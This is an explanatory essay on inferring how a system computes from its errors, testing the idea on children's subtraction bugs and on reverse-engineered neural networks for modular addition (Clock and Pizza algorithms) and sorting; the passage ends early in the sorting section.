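# Testing error-based diagnosis on neural networks whose algorithms are already known

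## Reading an algorithm off a network's errors

Error-based diagnosis means inferring how a system computes its answers from which inputs it gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives. Teachers use it with pupils, psychologists with the people they study, and machine learning researchers with neural networks. Usually nobody can check the inference, because nobody has an independent account of how the system works. But researchers have reverse-engineered a few small networks, working out how they reach their answers and testing the account by intervening on their parts. That account can serve as ground truth for testing whether the network's errors alone would have led to it.

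### Children's subtraction

The classic case is John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's 1978 study of how children get subtraction wrong. Suppose a child answers 42 − 17 with 35 instead of 25. The obvious explanation is that the child subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column (7 − 2 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3) instead of borrowing. Brown and Burton called such a fault a "bug", meaning a precisely defined wrong variant of the correct procedure, which the child follows faithfully.

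Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, had set out the method a year earlier. They broke subtraction into small procedures, such as finding a column difference or taking a borrow, and stored an average of two or three faulty versions beside each correct one. A program switches on the faulty versions, singly and in combination, works the pupil's problems with them, and keeps the versions that reproduce the pupil's answers. For instance, a pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 14222 for 15300 − 9522.

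The method could find a pattern in errors that looked random. One pupil in the 1977 report had spent much of the school year with a teacher who thought he made mistakes at random. Whenever a column added up to two digits, the pupil wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit, so 2975 + 1828 became 3191. That sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the final number, concluded that the pupil had trouble with word problems too.

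Brown and VanLehn's *Repair Theory* (1980) set a strict standard for such claims. To say that a child has a bug is to predict which problems the child will get wrong and the exact wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test. They attributed unsystematic errors to "slips", where the child does something unintended.

They needed a whole test because a single wrong answer can fit more than one bug, as with 42 − 17 = 35. Brown and VanLehn also list a bug in which the child borrows, adding ten to the column, but forgets to reduce the column to the left. That child computes 12 − 7 = 5 and 4 − 1 = 3, which also gives 35. Another problem is needed to tell the two bugs apart. On 81 − 38, the child who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger writes 57, and the child who forgets to reduce the next column writes 53.

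Several answers can mislead in the same way. In BUGGY, a game built by Brown and colleagues, teachers question a simulated pupil to work out its bug. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13, then tried 18 + 6 and 43 + 79 and got 15 and 23. They decided that the pupil was adding the carry digit to the units digit within each column (7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3), which fits all three answers. For the next problem, 21 + 39, their rule predicts 51, but the pupil answered 15. A cruder rule, adding up every digit in the problem regardless of column, gives all four answers. The team's test problems were too similar to their first example to expose the mistake.

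It is less clear how well the approach works on real children. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, modelled subtraction as a set of condition-and-action rules and produced most wrong strategies by leaving rules out or adding rules from other arithmetic tasks. On more than 1,500 problems worked by ten-year-olds, their model covered about two-thirds of the errors that did not come from misremembered number facts. They also explained the errors Brown and Burton had analysed in a different and simpler way. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (this is John Burton, not Brown's co-author), estimated that such programs failed to diagnose roughly half of children. When two models explain the same wrong answers, researchers can't inspect a child's procedure directly to see which model is right.

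### Trying a method on a system already understood

One response is to test the method on a system whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording (2017) did this for neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, that tracks each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated the chip as a brain, with three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its "behaviours", and applied the standard tools of neuroscience to it.

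In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so someone might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that finding "grossly misleading", because these transistors implement simple operations such as adding bits, which any game may use. Recording the transistors' activity was little more informative. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct part in setting it. The tools found plenty of structure in the data, but little of it resembled an engineer's explanation of the chip.

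Jonas and Kording tested recordings and removals, not patterns of wrong answers, so their result doesn't show whether error-based diagnosis works. Their design can still be used to test it, by picking a system with a known answer, applying the method as if the answer were unknown, and comparing the two. They also remark that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been performing a single operation over and over. Small networks that have learned one task come close to that condition, so they are an easier test than the chip was, and failure on them would count more heavily against a method.

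### What a diagnosis can recover

A diagnosis can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so "the right answer" needs splitting up. The usual division comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, and He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply it to neural networks. Their illustration is a supermarket cash register, and it gives three levels of recovery:

- **Function**: which output the system gives for each input. The cash register adds.
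- **Algorithm**: the steps that produce the output, and the form in which the system holds the numbers. The register might use decimal digits, start from the right and carry when a column overflows. It might equally use binary.
- **Implementation**: the physical parts that carry out the steps, for instance gears or silicon circuits. In a neural network these are particular groups of parameters and the values they produce.

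A decimal adding machine and a binary one print the same totals when they work, so correct answers can't distinguish them, but errors can. If a fault makes each machine drop every carry, then on 27 + 15 the decimal machine prints 32 and the binary one prints 20. The error reveals the algorithm, or at least how the machine represents numbers, but not the implementation, because a decimal machine prints 32 whether the fault is in a gear or a transistor.

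Errors can leave even the algorithm partly undetermined. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger treats each column separately, so working from left to right gives the same answer as working from right to left. We can therefore infer the rule for each column from the child's answers, but not the order in which the child worked through the columns.

### How researchers establish the ground truth

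Most of the reverse-engineered networks are small transformers. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which for arithmetic might be single digits and signs. It turns each token into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training, and usually adds another vector that marks the token's position. The network's layers then add to the resulting vector at each position.

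Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers add to the vector at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ it adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W x_j$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $A_{ij}$ are nonnegative and sum to one over $j$. The head computes these weights from the input, so it can draw on different positions for different inputs. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible answer, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

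Researchers interfere with parts of a network to learn which ones matter. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a part, for example by setting its output to zero, to see what depends on it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that such interventions can push a network into states it never met in training. The resulting errors may then be due more to the unfamiliar state than to the loss of the part.

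Activation patching disturbs the network less. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and checks how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" as an example. If copying a value from the Italy run into the France run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that value carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment can't detect information the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, so its findings depend on which prompts the researcher chooses.

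One way to judge whether an account of a network's algorithm counts as ground truth is to check it against the axioms in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025). At minimum, the account must give the same output as the network with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, for a small error rate $\epsilon$ and inputs from a stated distribution. Each step of the account must also match the corresponding component of the network, and replacing that component with the step must rarely change the network's answer. The same must hold for whole chains of steps, since small mismatches can compound. One of the paper's two test cases is a transformer that learned modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number.

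A ground truth of this sort is an approximation that holds for a stated kind of input, and it can be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often presented hypotheses as conclusions, and they cite cases where different groups explained the same phenomenon differently. So when an error-based diagnosis disagrees with the published account, the published account may occasionally be the wrong one.

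### Forward and backward inference

On a fixed set of test inputs, any mechanism $M$ determines a pattern of errors $E(M)$, which consists of the inputs it gets wrong and its outputs on them. Forward inference works out $E(M)$ from a known mechanism. For example, if a child always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, we can predict that the child will answer 57 for 81 − 38 and will be correct whenever no column needs a borrow. Backward inference tries to find $M$ from the observed errors. It is much harder because different mechanisms can produce the same errors, as with the two explanations of 35.

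Both kinds of inference are useful. Sharkey and colleagues count predicting unusual failures, which is forward inference, among the good tests of a proposed mechanism. But such predictions don't support error-based diagnosis. A researcher who already knows the algorithm and finds that the network's few mistakes fit it has shown that the algorithm explains the mistakes. The question under test here is whether someone without that knowledge would have arrived at the algorithm or at one of its rivals. Hindsight makes it easy to confuse explaining mistakes with diagnosing an algorithm from them, so the most convincing trials are those in which the person making the diagnosis does not know the answer.

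### Where the errors come from

The toy networks that researchers have managed to reverse-engineer are usually almost perfectly accurate, because a network that has learned one clean procedure is easier to describe than one that only partly works. But if a network makes no errors on the test inputs, $E(M)$ is empty, as it is for every other correct algorithm, so there are no errors from which to infer the algorithm. Researchers therefore have to get errors some other way, and each way adds an assumption.

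Researchers can change the inputs. In-distribution inputs resemble those in training, and out-of-distribution inputs are of a kind that training left out or almost never included, such as numbers with more digits than any the network has seen. (Staying accurate on longer inputs is called length generalization.) Anyone who can query the network can do this without access to its internals. The method assumes that the network handles unusual inputs with the same mechanism as ordinary ones, which can easily be false. If a transformer has a separate learned vector for each position, and training never used position 12, the vector there is arbitrary and the errors may reflect only that. The known algorithm may also stop describing the network on these inputs, because an account that meets the standard of Palumbo and colleagues meets it for one distribution of inputs and may not hold beyond it.

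Researchers can also stop training early, or use a copy of the network saved during training, and study an undertrained network that still makes mistakes on ordinary inputs. They don't need to look inside the network, but they do need control of the training or access to saved copies. This method assumes that the undertrained network already runs a rough version of the final algorithm. The network may instead use a heuristic, a shortcut that gives the right answer on many inputs without computing the task in general, and then its errors are evidence about the heuristic. A diagnosis that named the heuristic would be correct for the undertrained network but would be marked wrong if compared with the finished network's algorithm, so a fair test needs a ground truth for the undertrained network too.

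The remaining option is to ablate part of a working network and study the errors that follow. This assumes that the rest of the network carries on as before, so that the wrong answers show the algorithm with one step missing. Ablation requires full access to the network's internals, so someone who can only query the model can't use it. Whoever picks the part to remove has also usually learned something about the mechanism already, so the diagnosis doesn't rely on the errors alone.

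Children's arithmetic gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Brown and VanLehn modelled incomplete knowledge by deleting rules from a correct subtraction procedure and asking what a pupil would do when stuck. Without the rule for borrowing, the pupil gets stuck at any column where the top digit is smaller. A pupil who swaps the digits produces the smaller-from-larger bug. Another might write a zero in the column and move on, and a third might stop working on the problem. One missing rule can therefore lead to three different patterns of wrong answers. A network does not deliberately work around a removed part, but its remaining parts still compute something from the altered values, so its errors reflect both the missing step and whatever takes its place.

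## Modular addition: two known algorithms that fail on different sums

Modular addition, written $a + b \bmod p$, gives the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$, so $50 + 20 \bmod 59$ is 11. A twelve-hour clock works this way with $p = 12$, so a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one. The task has become a standard test case in interpretability, the study of how networks compute, because a very small transformer can learn it perfectly.

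Error-based diagnosis can't be used on a network that makes no errors, and researchers can't use unusual inputs to cause them. With $p = 59$ there are only $59 \times 59 = 3{,}481$ possible sums, and none is longer or more unusual than the rest. The errors have to come from an undertrained network or from ablation.

### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early and kept getting the others wrong until about the 10,000th pass through the training data, when its accuracy on pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. (Researchers call such a late jump grokking.)

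The algorithm they found, which later researchers named the Clock, places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w = 2\pi k/p$.

1. The embedding turns $a$ into the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $b$ into $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$. With $k = 1$ the numbers sit in order round the circle, like the hours on a dial. With $k = 3$ each number sits three places on from the one before.
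2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$ and $\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$. This step multiplies values that come from $a$ by values that come from $b$.
3. The last layer gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc$, which equals $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

The cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and is less than 1 for every other candidate, but the gap can be very small. On a single circle with $p = 59$, the highest-scoring wrong answer gets $\cos(2\pi/59) \approx 0.994$, so a slight inaccuracy anywhere in the network could change its answer. The trained networks avoid this by using several circles with different frequencies and adding up the scores. Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, but at a wrong answer some are high and others low, so they partly cancel.

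Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of those five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the real logits with that sum improved the network's loss on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) later showed that the algorithm is a special case of one that works for any finite group, a mathematical structure whose elements can be combined as numbers are in addition. They also found that networks differ in which special cases they learn, and in how many. The frequencies found in one network therefore don't carry over to another, even when both use the same form of algorithm.

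### The Pizza algorithm

Step 2 of the Clock needs multiplication, which a transformer can do through attention because the attention weights depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one network on addition modulo 59 with ordinary attention and another with attention weights fixed at a constant, so that its attention layer could only add the two embeddings. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles and learned the task perfectly, but only the ordinary network behaved roughly as the Clock predicts.

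Its algorithm, the Pizza, works inside the circle. The embeddings of $a$ and $b$ are the same as before, and the network takes their average, which is the midpoint between two points on the circle. By a standard identity, that midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

So the midpoint lies at half the angle the network needs, or on the opposite side of the centre if the factor in front is negative. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points closest to each answer's line form a pair of opposite slices, hence the name.

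The network still has to double the angle and get rid of the sign. Taking absolute values does both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. Applied to the midpoint, this gives approximately $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b))$, and the same operation after a rotation gives the matching sine. Absolute values are easy for an MLP layer whose nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Scoring then works as in the Clock, and each candidate gets

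$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the MLP layer manages the doubling in practice. Their account rests on the identity

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron (one of the numbers inside the MLP layer) has its own input phase $\phi$ and an output phase of almost exactly $2\phi$. It contributes one thin rectangle under the curve, and the layer adds up the rectangles. This was checked in detail on one network and confirmed in 150 more.

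The only difference between the two formulas is the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, which measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. It is 1 when $a = b$ and shrinks towards 0 as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint alone cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. When $p$ is odd, pairs can be nearly opposite but never exactly opposite.

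For a single pair $(a, b)$, though, the factor multiplies every candidate's score by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which score is highest. On one circle with an odd $p$, the Pizza formula therefore makes no mistakes if it is computed exactly. If the network's arithmetic is slightly off, the formula predicts that sums of nearly opposite pairs will go wrong first, because the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is smallest for those pairs.

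### Cutting the networks open

Zhong and colleagues kept only networks that reached 100% accuracy on validation data, so nobody could tell a Clock from a Pizza by its mistakes. To produce mistakes, they used an ablation procedure they call circle isolation. They computed the principal components of the embeddings (the directions along which the 59 vectors vary most), kept only two, which form a single circle, and ran the network as before.

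With one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a - b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Clock network's accuracy did not vary with $a - b$. With three circles (six components), the Pizza network got 91.4% right and the Clock network 100%. After circle isolation, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

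The scores of the isolated Clock network varied with $a + b$, which neither formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost exactly, so that all pairs with the same sum arrive at the same point, and that errors arise in the final scoring step. If that is right, a damaged Clock should tend to fail on all pairs with the same sum, such as every pair that adds up to 31. A damaged Pizza should instead fail on pairs whose numbers differ by a certain amount, whatever their sum. Plotting failures by sum and by difference would then distinguish the two algorithms without examining the wrong answers.

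The paper reports both 91.4% and 99.7% accuracy for the same three circles of the Pizza network because the two figures come from different ablations. The network also contains three weaker circles, the "accompanying pizzas", and an appendix gives 99.7% as the accuracy after removing only those. The 91.4% comes from removing everything outside six components, including a remainder of the embedding that belongs to none of the six circles. With all six circles in the embedding, accuracy returns to 100%. So the remainder, which looks negligible, accounts for about eight points of accuracy when the accompanying circles are missing. Anyone collecting errors by ablation would get about ten wrong sums from removing only the weaker circles and some 300 from removing the remainder as well, even though both networks would be described as "the Pizza with its three main circles".

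The accompanying circles help with the sums the main circles handle badly. Each has twice the frequency of its main circle. Substituting $2w$ for $w$ in the midpoint formula, and including the minus sign that Zhong and colleagues find in the network, gives candidate $c$ the score $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite on the main circle, $\cos(w(a-b))$ is close to $-1$, so the accompanying circle strongly favours the right answer where the main circle's score is close to zero. When $a$ and $b$ are close together, the sign is reversed and the accompanying circle counts against the right answer, but the main circle can easily outweigh it. On their own, the accompanying circles get only 16.7% of sums right.

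Undertrained networks are a less promising source of errors. While training a network with full attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like dependence on $a - b$ that gradually disappeared. The mistakes of an early copy of such a network might therefore point to the Pizza even if the finished network runs a Clock. In the network Nanda and colleagues trained, the Clock circuit formed while most answers to unseen sums were still wrong. Accuracy jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers that had been masking the circuit. For much of the time before that jump, the network's errors reflected memorisation.

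### Measures that use more than the answers

Zhong and colleagues also devised two measures that separate the algorithms in an intact network, with no ablation. The first, distance irrelevance, uses the logit that the network gives to the correct answer. Call it $L_{a,b}$. For each difference $d$, take the standard deviation of $L$ over all pairs whose numbers differ by $d$, average over $d$, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs:

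$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\left(L_{i,\,i+d}\right)}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\left(L_{i,j}\right)}.$$

$q$ is 0 when the difference between the inputs fully determines the score, and close to 1 when the difference has no bearing on it. The Pizza network had a $q$ of 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock.

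Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. It is the average cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two embeddings, over a sample of inputs and candidate answers. A Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect, and the measure should be close to 1. A Clock multiplies parts of one embedding by parts of the other, so the effect of changing the embedding of $a$ depends on $b$ and vice versa. The Pizza network scored 99.37% and the Clock network 33.36%.

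Neither measure is error-based diagnosis. Gradient symmetricity requires access to the embeddings, which are internal to the network. Distance irrelevance needs only the scores, which an outsider might have, but it doesn't measure mistakes and can be computed for a network that makes none. It detects whether the network is less sure of some right answers than of others, which someone who sees only the answers can't know. The intact network's scores therefore contain evidence that distinguishes the two algorithms, but error-based diagnosis uses only the answers.

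Even with the scores, a Pizza network can be hard to identify, because their dependence on $a - b$ can be partly hidden. Yip and colleagues found that the scores of supposed Pizza networks often look closer to the Clock's. They attribute this to secondary frequencies, at twice each main one, which compensate where the Pizza's factor is near zero. These frequencies are the accompanying circles described earlier, and the better they compensate, the less the final scores depend on $a - b$.

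Most of the trained networks may be running neither Clock nor Pizza. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy in the main experiments, only 34% had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work. An analyst who looks only for Clock and Pizza has the same limitation as Brown and Burton's program, which could only find bugs that someone had already put in its library.

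### What the wrong answers point to

The wrong answers themselves are also evidence, separate from which sums fail. Suppose the network answers $a + b + d$ instead of $a + b$, where $d$ is the offset. In both formulas, the score of that answer on one circle is proportional to $\cos(2\pi k d/p)$. If a disturbance affects all candidates about equally, the most likely wrong answer is the one with the highest score. The score is highest when $kd$ is as close as possible to a multiple of $p$ without being one, which means $kd \equiv \pm 1 \pmod p$. The offset $d$ is then the inverse of $k$ modulo $p$, or its negative.

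The circles that Zhong and colleagues isolated in the Pizza network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Frequency 44 is the same as 15, because $44 = 59 - 15$ and going round the circle the other way changes nothing. The inverses modulo 59 are easy to check:

- $3 \times 20 = 60$, so with only the frequency-3 circle the likeliest offsets are $\pm 20$.
- $15 \times 4 = 60$, so with only the frequency-15 circle they are $\pm 4$.
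- $17 \times 7 = 119 = 2 \times 59 + 1$, so with only the frequency-17 circle they are $\pm 7$.

For $10 + 15 = 25$, a network reduced to the frequency-3 circle would most likely answer 45 or 5 when it is wrong. These offsets and the scores that follow are calculated from the formulas, not measured from errors in a trained network.

Under the Pizza formula, the sums that fail also identify the frequency. The factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ is smallest when $k(a-b)$ is closest to half of 59, modulo 59. This happens at $a - b = \pm 10$ for frequency 3, $\pm 2$ for frequency 15, and $\pm 26$ for frequency 17. Each of these differences is half the offset of the likeliest wrong answer, modulo 59 (26 is half of 52, which is the same as $-7$). A Clock's frequency can be found only from the offsets, but a single-circle Pizza's can be found from either the offsets or the failing sums, and if the two results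 disagree, something in the diagnosis is wrong.

With several circles, the scores add together and the inverses are no longer a reliable guide. The table gives the score at selected offsets, assuming all circles have equal weight. The last column replaces frequency 17 with 27.

| Offset | Frequency 3 | Frequency 15 | Frequency 17 | Total for 3, 15, 17 | Total for 3, 15, 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
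| 0 (right answer) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| ±20 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.94 | 2.43 |
| ±4 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| ±24 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 1.98 |
| ±21 | 0.91 | −0.53 | 0.95 | 1.33 | −0.39 |
| ±7 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.56 | −0.14 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are offset from the right answer by $\pm 20$, $\pm 4$ and $\pm 24$. An analyst who inverted these offsets would correctly get frequencies 3 from 20 and 15 from 4, but would also get 27 from 24, and 27 is not one of the three frequencies. The offset $\pm 7$, which identified frequency 17 on its own, scores only 0.56.

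Checking the diagnosis against the data might not catch the mistake. As the last column shows, a network with frequencies 3, 15 and 27 has the same three closest rivals, in the order $\pm 20$, $\pm 24$, $\pm 4$. Someone who only listed the common wrong answers would find that the wrong set predicts all of them, much as the BUGGY team's rule fitted the first three sums they tried. To tell the sets apart, the analyst would have to count how often each offset occurs, because the three are almost tied with the correct set, while $\pm 20$ is well ahead with the wrong one.

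Equal weights are also an idealisation. In the Clock network of Nanda and colleagues, the five cosines had amplitudes between about 42 and 67. In a Pizza, each circle has its own factor, so the weights vary from sum to sum and are all equal only when $a = b$. When $a - b = 10$, almost the worst difference for the frequency-3 circle, the weights of frequencies 3, 15 and 17 are about 0.03, 0.13 and 0.93, so the scores depend almost entirely on frequency 17. The right answer scores 1.09, and its closest rivals, now at $\pm 7$, score 0.93. With frequency 27 in place of 17, the same sums would have a gap of only 0.05 between the right answer and its closest rivals, at $\pm 24$. Sorting a Pizza's wrong answers by $a - b$ could therefore reveal the frequency that is hard to see in the pooled errors. This wouldn't work for a Clock, because its weights don't depend on the input.

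Clock and Pizza both use frequencies, and on one circle they make the same wrong answers likely, so telling them apart depends on which sums fail, not on the offsets. Pooling all the mistakes, or recording only an error rate, would lose both the offsets and the failing sums.

Reading frequencies from offsets also assumes that the analyst knows to subtract the right answer from the wrong one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, studied a transformer that had learned to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found all frequencies in use in such networks, with no clear pattern. Nguyen relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which 3 must be raised to give that number modulo 113, so that multiplying numbers becomes adding their labels. Only four frequencies then stood out, and the network runs a Clock on the labels.

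The formula implies that an error in such a network would be off by a constant factor, not a constant difference. For one of the four frequencies, the factor is 47 or its inverse, 101. If the right product is 1, the most likely wrong answers are 47 and 101, and if it is 2, they are 94 and 89. The differences (46 and 100, then 92 and 87) look random, so someone who subtracted would conclude that the network guesses. Wrong answers can reveal a number-theoretic rule directly, as they do for the greatest-common-divisor networks discussed later, but only if one compares them with the right answers in a suitable way.

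### One algorithm or two?

All of this treats Clock and Pizza as different algorithms, as Zhong and colleagues do. To support the distinction, they trained many transformers with different widths and "attention rates", a parameter they introduced to interpolate between constant and ordinary attention. Networks with low rates tended to learn Pizzas and networks with high rates tended to learn Clocks. The boundary was fairly sharp and moved to higher rates as the networks got wider. Accuracy was the same on both sides, since every network they counted had perfect accuracy. They also allowed for hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

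*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) takes a different view of what counts as the algorithm. It compares the networks to the Chinese remainder theorem. If you know that a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because no other number below 91 satisfies both conditions. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the networks use an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the sets have in common.

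Each set consists of the right answer and the numbers a few steps away on either side, where the step size is the modular inverse of the frequency. For frequency 3 modulo 59, the step size is 20. The wrong-answer offset on a single circle is also 20, so on this account the offsets come from the structure that Clock and Pizza share.

The evidence comes from networks of one to four layers, with different architectures, moduli and training settings. In both Clock and Pizza networks, almost every first-layer neuron responds to $a$ and $b$ as a sum of two waves of the same frequency. Replacing neurons with such fitted waves kept accuracy at 100% across a wide range of settings, although the deeper layers of transformers needed an additional kind of wave. McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with $p$,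 and the counts in trained networks follow that curve. For $p = 59$, their bound implies that five randomly chosen frequencies give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores lower than the right one by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock mechanism does not occur in practice. They examined the shape that the inputs to all first-layer neurons of one frequency trace out as $a$ and $b$ vary. If the neurons treat $a$ and $b$ identically, the shape must be a filled disc, as with the Pizza's midpoints. If each neuron has unrelated phases for the two numbers, the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock's step 2 would give a circle, which their theorem rules out whenever neurons respond as simple sums of waves and their phases for the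 two inputs have the same distribution. They then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures. The ordinary-attention networks, which should be Clocks, looked almost the same as the constant-attention ones. The team also found the disc in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance over every combination of inputs and candidate answers, whereas the original gradient measure used a random sample of 100. Neither measure always separates networks with ordinary attention from networks with constant attention. They conclude that the two kinds are very close under all the measures they tried, but this overstates the similarity on gradient symmetricity, where the statistical distance between the architectures is 0.775, which their table labels a "very strong difference". For distance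 irrelevance, the distance is about 0.21 and the overlap is considerable. Their test also compares architectures rather than algorithms. Zhong and colleagues had already found a wide network with full attention that meets their definition of a Pizza (distance irrelevance 0.156, gradient symmetricity 0.995), so a measure that fails to separate the architectures may still separate the algorithms correctly.

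Some of the disagreement is about levels of description. Zhong and colleagues define a Pizza by its pattern of scores, which depends on $a - b$, and not by the circuit that computes it. McCracken and colleagues place their shared solution at the most abstract of Marr's levels and allow very different circuits to carry it out, so the two accounts are compatible. The claim that the Clock's circle does not arise inside real networks is harder to reconcile, since it concerns what the first layer computes, though the first layer is only part of the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that in the ordinary-attention networks a few first-layer neurons do compute the Clock's kind of term, with attention acting as a weak source of multiplication. A network that is mostly Pizza with some Clock mixed in would fit both their results and the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues expected.

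Whether a diagnosis identifies the algorithm depends on which of these views one accepts. Suppose an analyst sees that a damaged network fails at particular values of $a - b$ and concludes that it is a Pizza. Zhong and colleagues would say the analyst has identified the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues would say the analyst has identified a fact about the implementation, and that an analyst who inferred several frequencies from the wrong answers has come closer to the algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would accept the Pizza diagnosis, but they would object if an analyst saw no dependence on $a - b$ and diagnosed a Clock, because they hold that trained networks do not use that mechanism. On every view, the analyst would still be right about which sums the damaged network gets wrong.

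## Sorting: two learned methods with the same training accuracy

Unlike modular addition, sorting has many unusual inputs, such as longer lists or lists whose numbers are unusually close together. Testing a sorting network on these inputs might therefore reveal mistakes without any need to examine its internals. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) provide a good test of this approach in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*. They trained the same small transformer on the same lists, changing only its random starting weights, and got networks that reach the same training accuracy by two different methods.

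### One attention layer or two

Each network has two layers with one attention head per layer. It receives 16 different integers drawn at random from 1 to $N$, then a separator token, and writes the integers from smallest to largest. At each step it has to find the smallest input number larger than the one it just wrote. The difference between those two numbers is the gap, so the sorted list 3, 10, 11 has gaps of 7 and 1.

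Gatmiry and colleagues left out the vectors that mark position, so a failure on long lists must come from how the network handles the numbers, not from untrained position vectors.

All the networks that Gatmiry and colleagues analysed sorted 16-number lists perfectly. Ablating the first attention layer ruined every network. Ablating the second left some with full accuracy and reduced the others to almost zero, with hardly any in between. Gatmiry and colleagues call a network "single-stage" if it still works without the second attention layer and "two-stage" if it doesn't.

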